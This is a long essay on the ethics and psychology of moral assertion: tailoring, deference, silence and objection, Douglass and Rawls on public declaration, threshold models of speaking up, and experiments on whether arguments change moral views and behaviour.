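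A statement is weaker evidence if the speaker may have tailored it to her audience. Suppose that a candid Nora would call meat-eating wrong with probability 0.8 if it were wrong and 0.2 if it weren't, a likelihood ratio of four. But the other guests are vegans, and Tom can't tell whether Nora is sincere. He thinks there is an even chance that she says whatever her company wants to hear. The probability that she would call meat-eating wrong is then 0.9 if it is wrong and 0.6 if it isn't. The ratio falls to 1.5, so Tom should raise his credence only from 0.3 to about 0.39. If he put the chance that she was pleasing her company at just 10%, he should still raise it only to about 0.56.

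Suppose Nora said the same thing to a table of cattle farmers. She would have kept quiet if she wanted to please them, so her speaking shows that she is candid. The ratio returns to four, and Tom should move to 0.63 however suspicious he was beforehand. An unwelcome assertion can therefore be better evidence than a welcome one. This doesn't hold for a speaker who enjoys annoying people, because he might say it to farmers whether or not it was true.

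Tailoring can also mean leaving things out. In an exchange on an internet forum, one writer thought that the prospect of advanced AI makes stopping climate change less valuable than people suppose. The writer was willing never to say so, because many people would react by doubting that advanced AI was coming, and the writer thought it more important that they be right about that. Another participant objected that this was marketing. A drinks company could do the same by never criticising Pepsi in front of people who love it, and this would work just as well if the company's own claims were false. The first writer replied that some listeners don't respond rationally, and that sparing them an argument they would misuse is different from hiding one that ought to change their minds. The objector opposed authors trying to control what their audience concludes, but not their writing in language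 the audience understands.

Familiar language doesn't weaken an assertion as evidence, because it doesn't make the speaker more likely to assert something false. If someone leaves out unwelcome truths but never says anything they don't believe, what they do say can also keep its full value as evidence. But their silence loses its value, so a listener who hears about no drawbacks can't infer that there are none. This matters most when the listener has no other source.

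### Believing a moral claim because someone says so

Even if Nora is reliable, many philosophers think Tom would be making a mistake by simply taking her word for it. Their usual example is Alison Hills's case of Eleanor, who enjoys meat but realises that eating it raises moral questions. Instead of thinking about them, she asks a friend she knows to be trustworthy and believes the friend's answer that eating meat is wrong. Nobody would object if she had taken her friend's word on a factual question, such as whether animals can suffer.

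Hills (2013), in *Moral Testimony*, calls a moral claim made without reasons pure moral testimony. She discusses Eleanor, who relies on a friend's testimony of this kind, and asks what is wrong with doing so. Hills argues that the problem isn't a lack of moral knowledge, because people who believed nobody had any should stop making moral judgements altogether, whereas Eleanor's critics want her to make her own. The difficulty of identifying moral experts doesn't fully explain the problem either, because if widespread disagreement makes Eleanor's friend unreliable, it makes Eleanor unreliable too.

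Hills's explanation is that Eleanor gains knowledge but not understanding. People who understand why an action is wrong can follow an explanation of it, give one in their own words and apply the reasons to similar cases. Eleanor can't do this. If someone offers her oysters, or meat from a deer that died in a road accident, she has to ask her friend again. Hills also thinks Eleanor deserves less credit for acting well. Kant described two shopkeepers who give customers the right change, one out of duty and the other out of self-interest. Hills adds a third, who does so only because he has heard that it is right. He means well, but he isn't responding to what makes it right.

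This shows that understanding is better than knowledge alone, but a person who rejects reliable testimony may end up with neither. A short reply to Hills, *testimony and moral understanding* (2013), makes a similar point. Hills accepts that some people should defer, including children and adults with poor judgement. She discusses Karen Jones's example of Peter, who opposes sexism but is bad at recognising its subtler forms. He can sometimes see them once women explain their reasons, and Jones thinks that when he can't, he should take the women's word.

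In *Moral Deference*, the philosopher David Enoch argues that people ought to minimise their risk of doing wrong, other things being equal, and that this sometimes requires them to defer to a moral expert. Suppose Eleanor would judge correctly 70% of the time and her friend 90%. Deferring cuts her risk of error from 30% to 10%, and it would be strange to prefer the higher risk for the sake of thinking for herself.

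But Eleanor has to know that her friend is the better judge, and McGrath argued that nobody can check this independently. According to *Moral Deference and Deference to an Epistemic Peer*, moral deference looks suspicious because it means deferring to a peer. If that is right, people can make Eleanor's mistake outside morality too. It would be just as odd for one of the friends in the restaurant to replace her own answer with the other's.

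Eleanor can often satisfy both Hills and Enoch by giving up meat tonight, in case her friend is right, and continuing to think about it. This works because a few vegetarian dinners are a small sacrifice. If her friend had told her that she must report her brother to the police, she could do serious harm by reporting him if her friend was wrong, or by waiting if her friend was right.

### Whether "it is simply wrong" needs an explanation

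Simion argues that if assertion in general is meant to give hearers knowledge, and moral assertion is meant to give them understanding, then moral assertions should meet a higher standard. She proposes that people should make a moral assertion only if they know it is true and give an appropriate explanation. Eleanor's friend could have said that animals are living beings who deserve equal respect, and Eleanor could then have worked out for herself whether the conclusion followed.

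How much a speaker should explain depends on what the hearer already knows, how controversial the claim is, how much is at stake and how much time there is. Someone who shouts "Don't kill!" to stop a murder need not explain. A three-year-old who tells his mother that lying is wrong falls short of the standard, in Simion's view, but nobody should blame him for it.

*The Norm of Moral Assertion*, a reply to Simion, denies that explaining is the only or most reliable way to produce understanding. Eleanor might learn more from a well-chosen question or a visit to a farm. The reply also describes speakers who give no explanation and still seem beyond criticism. Moral assertions can have other purposes too. Someone who tells the victim of a beating "What he did was wrong" may be offering support, and the victim doesn't need to hear why it was wrong.

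A speaker who says "It is simply wrong" may be relying on reasons the audience already has. The sentence meets Simion's standard when said about slavery to almost any modern audience, but not when said about meat to Eleanor, who gains at most some evidence for the claim and a reason to look into it.

The speaker may instead mean that there is no deeper reason to give. Singer's premise that it is bad for people to die of hunger may be an example. Simion's proposal is hard to apply to such claims because explanations have to stop somewhere. If every moral assertion needed another moral claim behind it, nobody could properly assert any. The speaker could still describe what hunger does to a child, which may help a hearer understand the claim. It would also help to say that there are no further reasons, since otherwise hearers can't tell whether the speaker has none or is withholding them.

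### When silence counts as agreement

If Tom says nothing in reply, Nora may conclude that he agrees. The American philosopher Sanford Goldberg thinks that speakers are normally entitled to conclude at least that a silent listener hasn't rejected what they said. *Conversational silence, reconsidered* (Klieber, 2024) illustrates Goldberg's view with two fans of the band Queen. Charly says that the band's best-selling single was "Killer Queen", and Burcu, who knows that it was "Bohemian Rhapsody", says nothing. Goldberg regards conversation as cooperative, and Burcu's silence is uncooperative because it leaves Charly with a false idea of what Burcu thinks, and perhaps of the facts. Goldberg points out that at least ten languages have a proverb meaning that silence is consent, and that some organisations adopt a proposal if nobody objects.

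Goldberg says the presumption fails if the exchange isn't really cooperative, as when a stranger on a train won't stop talking, or if the listener has a better reason to stay quiet, such as danger or politeness.

Lackey (2018), in *Silence and Objecting*, replies that such cases are too common to count as exceptions. People save their objections for when they will matter, as parents do with teenagers. Prisoners and junior staff may not dare to object. Others are shy, tired, or from a culture that discourages open disagreement, and the speaker usually can't tell which reason explains the silence. Goldberg cites Martin Luther King's remark that "There comes a time when silence is betrayal". Lackey observes that King was urging Americans to speak out against the Vietnam War, which would have been unnecessary if people always spoke up when they disagreed.

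Klieber also thinks people must interpret silence case by case, since it can even communicate disagreement. *Eloquent Silences* argues that silence meant to communicate something often signals that the conversation has gone wrong. For example, a guest who goes quiet after a racist joke isn't accepting it. Goldberg answers in *Silence Misinterpreted* that his presumption helps explain what is wrong with silencing people. Those in power can mistake a frightened person's silence for agreement because silence ordinarily suggests agreement.

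Bayes' rule can be used to calculate how strongly silence suggests support. Suppose the head of a department makes a proposal that each member of staff is as likely to support as to oppose. If 90% of supporters and 30% of opponents would stay silent, a supporter is three times as likely to be silent as an opponent, so someone's silence raises the probability that they support the proposal from 50% to 75%. If junior staff are afraid to object, so that 80% of opponents would stay silent, a supporter is only about 1.1 times as likely to be silent, and the probability rises only to 53%. Goldberg's presumption is therefore reasonable where objecting is easy, but the head of department should not rely on it with junior staff who are afraid, and could ask them for anonymous comments instead.

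People sometimes have a duty to speak up. *The Duty to Object* (Lackey 2018) gives the example of a colleague who says at a gathering that someone plagiarised part of a book. A listener who knows that this is only a rumour should say so, to protect the accused and to keep the others from believing something unfounded. People don't have to correct every falsehood they hear, because that would take too much time. The duty also weakens if others have already objected, whereas the duty to keep a promise doesn't lapse when someone else keeps theirs.

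Lackey thinks the duty to object also depends on social status. If a professor makes a sexist remark, a tenured white male colleague may have a stronger duty to object than a black woman in a junior post, because he risks less and people are more likely to listen to him. She cites an experiment in which Kevin Munger used automated Twitter accounts to rebuke people for racist harassment. The harassers significantly reduced their use of slurs when the rebuke came from an account that appeared to belong to a white man with many followers. The experiment supports her claim about influence, but a less influential person's objection may still matter to the target of the remark.

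Lackey holds that an objection only has to add the speaker's dissent to the conversation in order to correct the record, even if the speaker expects to convince nobody. Such an objection may not be a good one, and Aird complains in *Objecting and quiescing, Aptly* that philosophers have neglected what makes an objection good. But a person who doesn't want to debate can still meet Lackey's minimal standard. If Tom says "I don't agree, but let's not argue about it," he gives Nora no reason to change her mind, but she can no longer take his silence for agreement.

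## Declaring a conviction in public

On 5 July 1852, Frederick Douglass told an audience in Rochester, New York, that he would not argue that slavery was wrong. Douglass had escaped from slavery and become a famous campaigner against it. He was speaking to a ladies' antislavery society about Independence Day, and most of his listeners were white. In his speech, *What to the Slave Is the 4th of July?*, he imagined one of them complaining that abolitionists would win more people over if they argued more and denounced less. He answered that "where all is plain there is nothing to be argued", and that the times called for "scorching irony, not convincing argument".

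### What Douglass argued and what he asserted

Douglass did argue, though, often while saying that he had no need to. He asked whether he must prove that a slave is a man, and then pointed out that Virginia punished 72 crimes with death if a black man committed them, but only two of these if a white man did. Southern states also made it a crime to teach slaves to read. Nobody passes such laws about cattle. Written out, the argument is roughly this:

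1. Lawmakers hold someone responsible for crimes only if they accept that he is a moral and intellectual being.
2. Southern lawmakers hold slaves responsible for crimes.
3. So Southern lawmakers accept that slaves are moral and intellectual beings.

The argument is valid, but it shows only that slaveholders can't consistently treat a slave as an animal, since they already accept that he isn't one. To show that they were right about this, Douglass listed what black Americans were doing at the time, from building ships and digging for gold to working as lawyers, doctors and teachers.

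He argued more briefly that people have a right to liberty, telling his listeners that they had "already declared it" in the Declaration of Independence. He added that every man knows slavery is wrong for himself. That remark contains most of a second argument, since a man who knows it would be wrong to enslave him needs to explain why it isn't wrong to enslave others. He said only that what is inhuman cannot be divine when he took up the question of whether God had established slavery.

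He also said he didn't intend to argue about the Constitution, but then asked why a document meant to protect slavery would never mention it. He argued that a deed giving Rochester a piece of land would mention land. This was his weakest argument, because the Constitution does require states to return an escaped "person held to service or labour", and most people understood that this meant slaves.

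Douglass declined to argue for one moral premise. He described how slaveholders worked people without wages, whipped them, sold them at auction and broke up their families, asked whether he had to argue that this was wrong, and answered, "No! I will not." He defended many of the claims around that premise, but supported the premise itself only with this description.

Douglass refused to argue because he thought his audience lacked the will to act, not information. "It is not light that is needed, but fire", he said. That was plausible in a room full of people who already opposed slavery, but his claim that nobody doubted the slave's humanity was too strong. Some educated people did dispute it, and two years later he was willing to argue the point. In *The Claims of the Negro, Ethnologically Considered*, a long address at a college in Ohio, he argued against scientists who said that black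 and white people had separate origins.

### Rawls on declaration, conjecture and witnessing

Douglass condemned slavery in the name of God as well as the Constitution. Political philosophers disagree about how far religious convictions belong in politics. In *The Idea of Public Reason Revisited*, Rawls (1997) started from the fact that citizens of a free society will hold conflicting religious and moral doctrines. He thought that when they make laws about basic rights and justice, they owe one another reasons that others could reasonably accept as free and equal citizens. He called this public reason. For example, the theologian Michael Servetus could understand why John Calvin wanted to burn him for heresy, but nobody could expect him to accept Calvin's reasons as an equal citizen.

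The duty is moral, not legal. It applies to judges, officials and candidates for office, and other citizens fulfil it by holding those people to it. It doesn't apply to discussion in churches, universities or the press. Even a candidate may appeal to religion at any time, provided they give sufficient political reasons "in due course".

Rawls distinguished public reason from several other ways of speaking. In one of these, which he called declaration, people state their own doctrine without expecting others to share it, and show how it leads them to support a just constitution. A Christian might cite the parable of the Good Samaritan and then defend aid to the poor in terms that an atheist could accept. Declaration is meant to reassure people who suspect that a speaker's religion makes her a danger to their rights.

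Conjecture means arguing from premises that the speaker doesn't hold. An atheist might try to show Muslims that their own faith supports religious freedom. Rawls thought this was legitimate only if the atheist said openly that he didn't share their premises, since otherwise he would be manipulating them.

Witnessing, which Rawls described in a footnote, comes closest to stating a conviction without arguing for it. His example is Quakers who tell other citizens about the religious basis of their pacifism but accept that the law is legitimate and obey it. They want others to know how deep their opposition goes, but don't offer reasons everyone could share. Jonkers (2022), in *Witnessing as an Alternative Approach of Religious Truth*, observes that Rawls valued witnessing but gave it a rather marginal role. Rawls also had in mind a fully just society, where those who lose a vote have at least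 had a fair one, whereas slaves had no vote at all.

Rawls thought the abolitionists met his condition for bringing religion into politics, because their doctrines supported basic constitutional values. He admitted that he didn't know whether they saw themselves as meeting it. Douglass is an easy case because he appealed to the Declaration and the Constitution. But Douglass spent most of the speech accusing his country of a crime, and none of Rawls's categories covers that.

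### Kaveny on deliberation and indictment

Cathleen Kaveny, an American professor of law and theology, treats accusation as a separate category. *Prophecy and Casuistry* (Kaveny, 2006) discusses a quarrel that MacIntyre's account of moral debate doesn't explain. During the 2004 presidential election, American Catholics who shared a moral tradition fell out bitterly over abortion and torture. Kaveny suggests that some of these clashes came from different styles of speaking rather than different premises. Some people reasoned about cases, while others denounced in the manner of the Hebrew prophets.

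Kaveny and Stricherz (2016) discuss Kaveny's later book *Prophecy without Contempt* in a work of the same title. Kaveny distinguishes deliberation, in which people give reasons for and against a policy, from prophetic indictment, which she compares to a criminal charge. A prosecutor takes the law for granted and accuses the defendant of breaking it. When Isaiah condemned the haughty women of Jerusalem for their tinkling anklets, he gave them no chance to reply that an anklet was a present from a great-grandmother. Kaveny thinks indictment can shake people out of indifference to an entrenched evil, but she also calls it "moral chemotherapy" because it can do more harm than good.

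BC Law Magazine's *Putting Prophetic Rhetoric in Its Place* (2018) describes one view of when prophetic rhetoric is fitting. The question should be a fundamental moral one, not whether a tax rate should be 30 or 40 per cent. Prophetic rhetoric is suited to cases where ordinary discussion has become "corrupted", as when one side suppresses crucial information. Speakers should also consider the consequences, which may include losing any hope of talking to their opponents again.

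In the discussion of her book, Kaveny adds that indictment works best against conduct that people widely regard as violating their community's basic agreement. A driver who knew the speed limit will accept a speeding fine, but one who thinks there was no limit will resent it. She concludes that Americans now use indictment most often in situations where it is least likely to work.

Douglass has trouble meeting this last condition. In 1852, Americans disagreed about whether slavery violated their basic agreement, and Kaveny notes that slavery's defenders preached fiery sermons too. Douglass could reply that his listeners accepted the standard, since they celebrated the Declaration every July, but were failing to apply it. But almost any reformer can say something similar. If reformers had to wait until most people agreed that a practice broke the rules, they would have to keep quiet when the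 practice was most secure. It is also unclear how Kaveny applies the condition. According to Commonweal's review of her book, she considers abortion a suitable subject for indictment but not, for now, animal rights, although Americans are deeply divided over abortion too.

She is more convincing about what happens when both sides use indictment. People can cooperate with someone they think is mistaken about abortion, but they can hardly cooperate with someone they have called a servant of evil. Each side's activists energize the other's, and people in the middle stop listening. Those who indict are also better at condemning an evil than at planning how to remove it, so they may attack allies who propose an imperfect remedy.

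Kaveny therefore wants speakers to condemn actions without showing contempt for people. Her model is the prophet who laments his own people's sins and wants them to flourish, rather than the one who calls for the destruction of Babylon. She regards Martin Luther King's "I Have a Dream" speech as the best modern example, because it offers reconciliation as well as blame. In a Contending Modernities symposium on the book, one contributor argues that King also shows how indictment and deliberation can work together. Douglass combined them too. He gave reasons for much of his accusation, called his listeners "fellow citizens" and ended by saying that he did not despair of the country.

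Mark Stricherz, the journalist who responded to Kaveny, thought she had paid too little attention to the audience. King gave his speech in Washington, not in Mississippi, to a crowd that already agreed with him, and Douglass's audience was also friendly. If such speeches mostly reach people who share the speaker's view, they have to make a difference in some way other than changing their listeners' minds about slavery or segregation.

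### Hidden opinions

People who agree with a speaker may not know how many others agree. The economist Timur Kuran calls it preference falsification when people misrepresent what they want because of social pressure. In *Private Truths, Public Lies* (1995), he discusses Václav Havel's example of a greengrocer in communist Czechoslovakia who displays the slogan "Workers of the world, unite!" in his shop window. The greengrocer doesn't care about the slogan but wants to avoid trouble. Passers-by see similar signs everywhere and conclude that opposition would be lonely and dangerous, so they put up signs too.

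Kuran used this idea to explain why so few people foresaw the revolutions of 1989. A few months after the Berlin Wall fell, pollsters asked East Germans whether, a year earlier, they had expected a peaceful revolution, and 76% said it had completely surprised them. If many people had been hiding their discontent, even the discontented could have underestimated how common it was. The explanation is plausible, but easier to give afterwards than beforehand, because opinions are hard to measure while people are hiding them.

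Private conversations may not be enough to reveal people's convictions. University of Illinois lecture slides describe a 1999 model by Michael Chwe, in which people join a revolt only if enough others will, and know how willing someone is only if that person has told them. Suppose three nurses would each sign a complaint if all three signed. Each has privately told the other two, so everyone knows that everyone is willing. But Ana doesn't know that Ben and Carla have talked, so she thinks Ben may be unsure about Carla and refuse to sign. Ana therefore doesn't sign. If all three say at a staff meeting that they are willing, each knows that the others have heard it. Their willingness is then common knowledge, meaning that everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on.

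### Granovetter's thresholds

In *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978), the sociologist Mark Granovetter defined a person's threshold as the number or proportion of others who must do something before that person will do it too. He showed how much can depend on one person being willing to go first. His main example was a riot, but he also applied the model to strikes and voting. It fits people deciding whether to state an unpopular opinion, too.

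Imagine 100 people who share such an opinion. One has a threshold of 0 and will speak whatever the others do. One has a threshold of 1, another a threshold of 2, and so on up to 99. The first person speaks, so the person with a threshold of 1 speaks too. Now two people have spoken, so the person with a threshold of 2 speaks, and this continues until all 100 have spoken.

Suppose the person with a threshold of 1 had a threshold of 2 instead, and everyone else stayed the same. The first person would speak, but nobody would follow, because everyone else is waiting for at least two people. Only one person would speak in this group, compared with 100 in the original, even though the two groups have almost the same opinions and courage.

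The general rule is:

*r*(*t* + 1) = *F*(*r*(*t*))

Here *r*(*t*) is the number who have joined by step *t*, and *F*(*x*) is the number of people whose threshold is *x* or lower. The process stops when *F*(*r*) = *r*. In the second group, only the first speaker has a threshold of 1 or lower, so *F*(1) = 1 and nobody else joins. Granovetter remarked that newspapers would describe the first crowd as radicals and the second as solid citizens watching a lone troublemaker. Both reports would be wrong, because an observer can't infer what people want from what the group does.

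One declaration can therefore have a large effect or almost none. If one of the two people in the second group with a threshold of 2 speaks anyway, two people have spoken, so the other joins and everyone else follows. But if everyone with a threshold between 1 and 9 instead waited for 10 people to speak, one extra speaker would bring the total only to two. Nine people would have to speak against their own inclination before the rest followed.

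Granovetter did not test the model on real groups, and later work suggests that it exaggerates how fragile groups are. *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior II* (Macy and Evtushenko, 2020) simulated groups of 100 with thresholds spread around an average of 25. When everyone followed their threshold exactly, about a quarter of the groups reached nearly full participation and the others failed. When people acted against their threshold about 3% of the time on average, the groups converged on full participation within 25 rounds. Groups of ten stayed unpredictable. One person's decision to speak can determine the outcome on a small committee, but in a large public whose members care a lot about a question, somebody else will probably speak up eventually.

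### What experiments show about speaking up

In the 1950s, the psychologist Solomon Asch tested whether people would say something they could see was false. Groups of students had to say aloud which of three lines was the same length as a fourth. Only one student in each group was a real participant, and the others worked for Asch and sometimes all gave the same wrong answer. Asch reported in *Opinions and Social Pressure* (1955) that participants went along with the group in about 37% of these trials, although people judging the lines alone made mistakes less than 1% of the time.

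When one of Asch's helpers gave the right answer, participants made only about a quarter as many errors. This could be because the helper confirmed what they saw, or because he spared them from being the only dissenter. In another version, the helper disagreed with the group but gave an answer even further from the truth, and participants still made errors only 9% of the time. Having another dissenter therefore seems to help even when he is wrong. When a helper who had been answering correctly switched to the group's side halfway through, participants' errors rose to about the same level as when no helper dissented.

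Asch's participants could check the answer by looking, which people can't do with a moral question. Bursztyn, González and Yanagizawa-Drott (2020) studied a real moral dispute in *Misperceived Social Norms*. They recruited 500 young married men in Riyadh, Saudi Arabia, where many women needed their husband's support to take a job. The men answered questions anonymously in sessions with others from their area. About 87% agreed that women should be allowed to work outside the home, but roughly three-quarters of the men underestimated how many others in their session agreed.

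The researchers told a randomly chosen half of the men the true figure. All the men then chose between a gift card and signing their wives up for a job-matching service. Of the men who had learned the figure, 32% chose the service, compared with 23% of the others. Three to five months later, 16% of the informed men's wives had applied for a job outside the home and 6% had been to an interview, compared with 6% and 1% of the other wives. About 9% of the informed men's wives were employed, compared with about 7% of the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

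Most of these men already thought women should be allowed to work, so they didn't need an argument for it. Learning what other men thought changed their behaviour, but they learned it from an anonymous count, not from one man's declaration. A single speaker can show that he agrees, and perhaps encourage others to say so, but he can't tell an audience that 87% of them agree.

Similar mistakes about public opinion are common elsewhere. *Globally Representative Evidence on the Actual and Perceived Support for Climate Action* (Andre, Boneva, Chopra and Falk, 2024) reports a survey of nearly 130,000 people in 125 countries. In it, 69% said they would give 1% of their household income every month to fight global warming, but respondents guessed on average that only 43% of people in their country would. Some of this gap may exist because people promise more than they would pay, which would make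 the guesses more accurate than they look.

Correcting such mistakes doesn't always achieve much. *What We Think Others Think About Climate Change* (Geiger et al., 2025) found that people in 11 countries underestimated how many others shared their concern about the climate. Telling them the real figures had little effect, though it may have made them slightly more willing to express their own opinion. Fear of disapproval may have been a bigger obstacle for Saudi husbands than it is for people who would like to do more about the climate but find it expensive or inconvenient.

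### When few people agree, or many agree on something false

All of this depends on people already agreeing with the speaker and hiding it. If Granovetter's 100 people kept quiet because they disagreed with the first speaker, they would not sincerely join in, whatever their thresholds. They might still join insincerely if they came to think everyone else agreed, and the slogans in shop windows could spread this way as easily as the protests against them.

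The mechanism also works for bad causes, because learning that an opinion is popular makes people readier to express it, whatever its merits. Granovetter listed rumours among the uses of his model, since some people will repeat a story after hearing it once and others only after hearing it several times. The model doesn't take into account whether the story is true. In *From Extreme to Mainstream* (2020), Bursztyn, Egorov and Fiorin offered Americans money to authorise a donation to a strongly anti-immigration organisation. People were normally less willing to do this if others might find out, but the difference disappeared when the researchers first told them that Donald Trump was certain to win their state in the 2016 election.

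A declaration can also reveal that the speaker is nearly alone. Suppose an employee thinks there is a 50% chance that most of her colleagues secretly share her objection to a policy, and she announces it at a meeting. If most of them agree with her, there is an 80% chance that at least one will say so. If few do, the chance is 20%. When nobody speaks, the probability that most agree falls from 50% to 20%. Everyone else at the meeting can make the same inference, so colleagues who did agree may become more reluctant to say so. The silence is weaker evidence if they are afraid of their manager, but few people in the room are likely to take that into account.

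Organisers of a public statement, such as an open letter on AI, can reduce this risk by collecting signatures privately and publishing only if enough people sign. Nobody has to go first, and a failed attempt doesn't embarrass anyone or discourage the next one. But the public then sees only the successful letters, and readers who don't know how many people declined to sign can't tell how common the signatories' view is.

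## What experiments show about changing moral views

The Saudi men who learned what their neighbours thought changed their behaviour, but most of them already believed that women should be allowed to work. Changing a moral opinion may be harder than bringing a hidden one into the open, and some psychologists doubt that argument often changes moral opinions. Researchers have tested the effects of arguments, stories and, more recently, conversations with AI systems. These experiments can measure how much people's opinions change, but people can also change their opinions for bad reasons.

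### Moral dumbfounding

Much of the doubt about whether argument changes moral views comes from a 2000 study by the American psychologist Jonathan Haidt and two colleagues. They read students at the University of Virginia a story about Julie and Mark, a brother and sister, both students, who decide to have sex once while on holiday in France. The pair use two kinds of contraception, enjoy it, keep it secret and feel closer afterwards. The researchers then asked whether what the pair did was OK. If a student said no and mentioned birth defects, an interviewer pointed out the contraception. If the student said that the pair would get hurt, the interviewer replied that no harm had come to them.

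Many students ran out of reasons and said they just knew it was wrong. The researchers called this moral dumbfounding, which means keeping a moral judgement without being able to support it. *The causal cognition of wrong doing* explains that the researchers also used a dilemma about a man who can save a loved one only by stealing, and expected students to weigh that case calmly instead.

The study was never formally published, but it became famous. Royzman, Kim and Leeman (2015), in *The curious tale of Julie and Mark*, report that 20% of the students said at the start that the act was OK, and 32% said so at the end. Haidt thought that a flash of revulsion had produced the judgement and that the students had looked for reasons only afterwards. In a related experiment, the researchers gave people a mental task during the interview. According to *Moral Dumbfounding*, a set of lecture notes,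 this left more of them dumbfounded but didn't change their judgements or make them easier to persuade. That is what one would expect if their reasoning had not produced the judgements.

Royzman and colleagues suspected that the students had a good reason and that the interviewer had talked them out of mentioning it. They compared the students to Cassie, who refuses a can of tuna because dolphins may have died for it. The colleague who bought it tells her he has researched the brand and no dolphins were killed. If she still refuses, she may doubt his research. Likewise, someone told that incest did Julie and Mark no harm may not believe it.

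In three studies, participants mostly didn't believe that the act was harmless. They doubted, for example, that the relationship would be unaffected. After hearing counterarguments, they could be led to show every sign of dumbfounding, including admitting that they had no reasons, but they later took this back. Some may have gone along with the interviewer out of politeness, as Asch's students went along with the group. Others may have thought the act wrong in itself, whether or not it caused harm. After accounting for what participants believed about harm and what they thought could make an act wrong, the researchers estimated that about 0% were dumbfounded.

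This undermines the claim that the students had no reasons. But it doesn't show that their reasons produced the judgement, since disgust at incest may itself make people refuse to believe that it did no harm.

People may also struggle to explain why incest is wrong because they never have to. *Moral Judgment as Categorization (MJAC)* suggests that people learn that taboo acts are wrong without hearing much discussion of why. *Just wrong?* (McHugh, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a 2016 petition to a Scottish committee to legalise incest between consenting adults. The committee rejected it unanimously in less than a minute, without addressing the petitioner's claims. If this explanation is right, people who treat a question as closed keep the right answer but forget the case for it, as the Mills predicted.

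### Teaching students about meat

The American philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel had found that ethics professors behave no better than other professors, from giving to charity to returning library books. So when he and two colleagues, one of them Peter Singer, tested whether an ethics class would change what students ate, he predicted that it wouldn't, though his colleagues thought it would.

For *Do Ethics Classes Influence Student Behavior?*, Schwitzgebel, Cokelet and Singer divided 1,332 students at a Californian university into two groups. One group read a ten-page article by James Rachels, which argues that the pleasure of eating meat doesn't justify the suffering of factory-farmed animals, and discussed it for 50 minutes with a teaching assistant. They could also watch a short film with footage from farms. The other group did the same with an article by Singer on giving to charity.

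In an anonymous questionnaire about a week later, 43% of the meat group agreed that eating factory-farmed meat is unethical, compared with 29% of the charity group. The researchers also obtained 13,642 receipts from campus restaurants for 495 of the students. Before the class, 52% of each group's purchases of at least $4.99 contained meat. Afterwards, the figure was 45% for the meat group and still 52% for the charity group. The meat group had therefore given up about one meat purchase in eight, and the effect lasted at least several weeks, though hardly anyone became a vegetarian.

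Not all the results favoured Singer. The researchers also gave students a $10 voucher for one restaurant, and in each group only 10% of those who used it bought a meatless meal. Few students used the voucher, so this test could have missed a modest effect. Singer's article on charity may even have backfired, since the students who read it were less inclined to give up luxuries than those who read about meat.

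The class shifted opinion by 14 percentage points, while Haidt's interviewer shifted it by 12 on a question where argument is supposed to have no effect. The comparison is rough because Haidt had no control group. But it suggests that readers took his study as evidence against argument partly because they noticed the many students who kept their view more than the few who changed it.

Cokelet thought the class had worked by getting students to think. Daily Nous' *Moral Philosophy Courses Can Change Students’ Behavior* quotes the remark that it is "heartening" to learn what rational thinking can do. The experiment couldn't establish that thinking was the cause, because the film might have upset the students, and they might have wanted to please or copy the teaching assistants in the meat group, who were all vegetarians.

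Schwitzgebel, Cokelet and Singer (2021) separated some of these influences in a second experiment, reported in *Students Eat Less Meat After Studying Meat Ethics*. They gave the Rachels article to 730 students, but showed the film in only about half of the classes and used mostly non-vegetarian assistants. Agreement that eating factory-farmed meat is unethical rose from 35% to 51% with the film and from 37% to 56% without it, so the film did not add to the change in opinion. It may have had more effect on behaviour. The share of purchases containing meat fell from 30% to 21% among students who saw the film and from 30% to 25% among those who didn't, while it stayed at about 30% in a comparison group that took none of the classes. Only 113 of the students used their cards at the restaurants, so the smaller fall could be due to chance.

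Of these experiments, this one also comes closest to testing a plain statement of conviction. Some assistants told their students whether they ate meat. Afterwards, students whose assistant reported being vegetarian were somewhat more critical of meat-eating than students whose assistant reported eating meat. They were also more willing to pledge to avoid factory-farmed meat for a day (31% compared with 20%). But the assistants chose whether to tell their students, so those who did may have differed in other ways, and all the students had read the same argument. Purchases fell by similar amounts whichever kind of assistant the students had.

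Other students' declarations may have mattered more. The share who pledged ranged from 5% in one class to 79% in another. One assistant reported that a student stood up and announced they would pledge, which seemed to encourage the rest. As in Granovetter's crowd, the outcome in a class like this can depend on whether somebody goes first.

Students who changed their opinion about eating meat often kept buying it. Among those who agreed after the class that eating factory-farmed meat is unethical, 20% of purchases contained meat, compared with 26% among the others. Surveys of moral opinions are therefore a poor guide to what people will do, and some students may have bought less meat without changing their opinion.

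The researchers mention as a limitation that the restaurants didn't advertise any meat as humanely raised. Offering such meat would have been a better test of whether the students were responding to reasons, because Rachels's argument is about the suffering of animals on factory farms. Students who had followed the argument should have been more willing to buy humanely raised meat than factory-farmed meat, while students who had merely come to find meat disgusting would have avoided both. Hills would call the preference for humanely raised meat a sign of understanding, because those students would be applying the reason to a new case.

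Other trials give some idea of how long such changes last. Schwitzgebel and colleagues describe an experiment with 215 economics students, half of whom heard a talk about the effects of meat on the climate and on health. Meat fell from about 58% to 54% of their purchases but returned to roughly its old level by the end of the academic year. A pamphlet may have less effect than a class. *Changing Hearts and Plates* reports a trial in which students received either a pamphlet asking them to stop eating meat for the animals' sake or one that didn't mention diet. Data on over 200,000 food purchases showed no clear lasting effect overall.

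### Arguments and stories about charity

Singer argues for giving money to famine relief, and donations are easy to count. *Engaging Charitable Giving* (Schwitzgebel, McVey and May, 2022) reports four online experiments. Participants read a philosophical argument for giving, a story about a child whose life had improved thanks to donations, both, or something neutral, such as a passage from a school physics textbook. They then said how much they would give or decided whether to donate part of a possible bonus.

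The stories raised donations, but Schwitzgebel recalled in Nautilus, a science magazine, that the arguments never did. He wondered whether he and his colleagues were just bad at writing them, so he and the psychologist Fiery Cushman held a contest. According to *Contest Winner! A Philosophical Argument That Effectively Convinces Research Participants to Donate* (2020), an argument would win $500 for its author and $500 for a charity of the author's choice if it got people to donate more than a control group did. Entries had to be fairly dry, without much story or emotion, and the organisers planned to test the best 20.

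The winning argument, by Singer and the philosopher Matthew Lindauer, was about trachoma, an infection that slowly blinds children in poor countries. A donation of about $25 can prevent it. Singer and Lindauer suggested that most readers would pay $25,000 or more, if they could, to save their own child's sight. They argued that a stranger's child must matter at least a thousandth as much.

This is a real argument, with a premise that readers can reject. It also makes readers imagine their own child going blind, so it is hard to tell how much of its effect came from the reasoning. An argument could also win by luck. If 20 arguments with no effect each had a 2.5% chance of beating the control group by accident, there would be roughly a 40% chance that at least one of them did, so a winning argument needs a further test.

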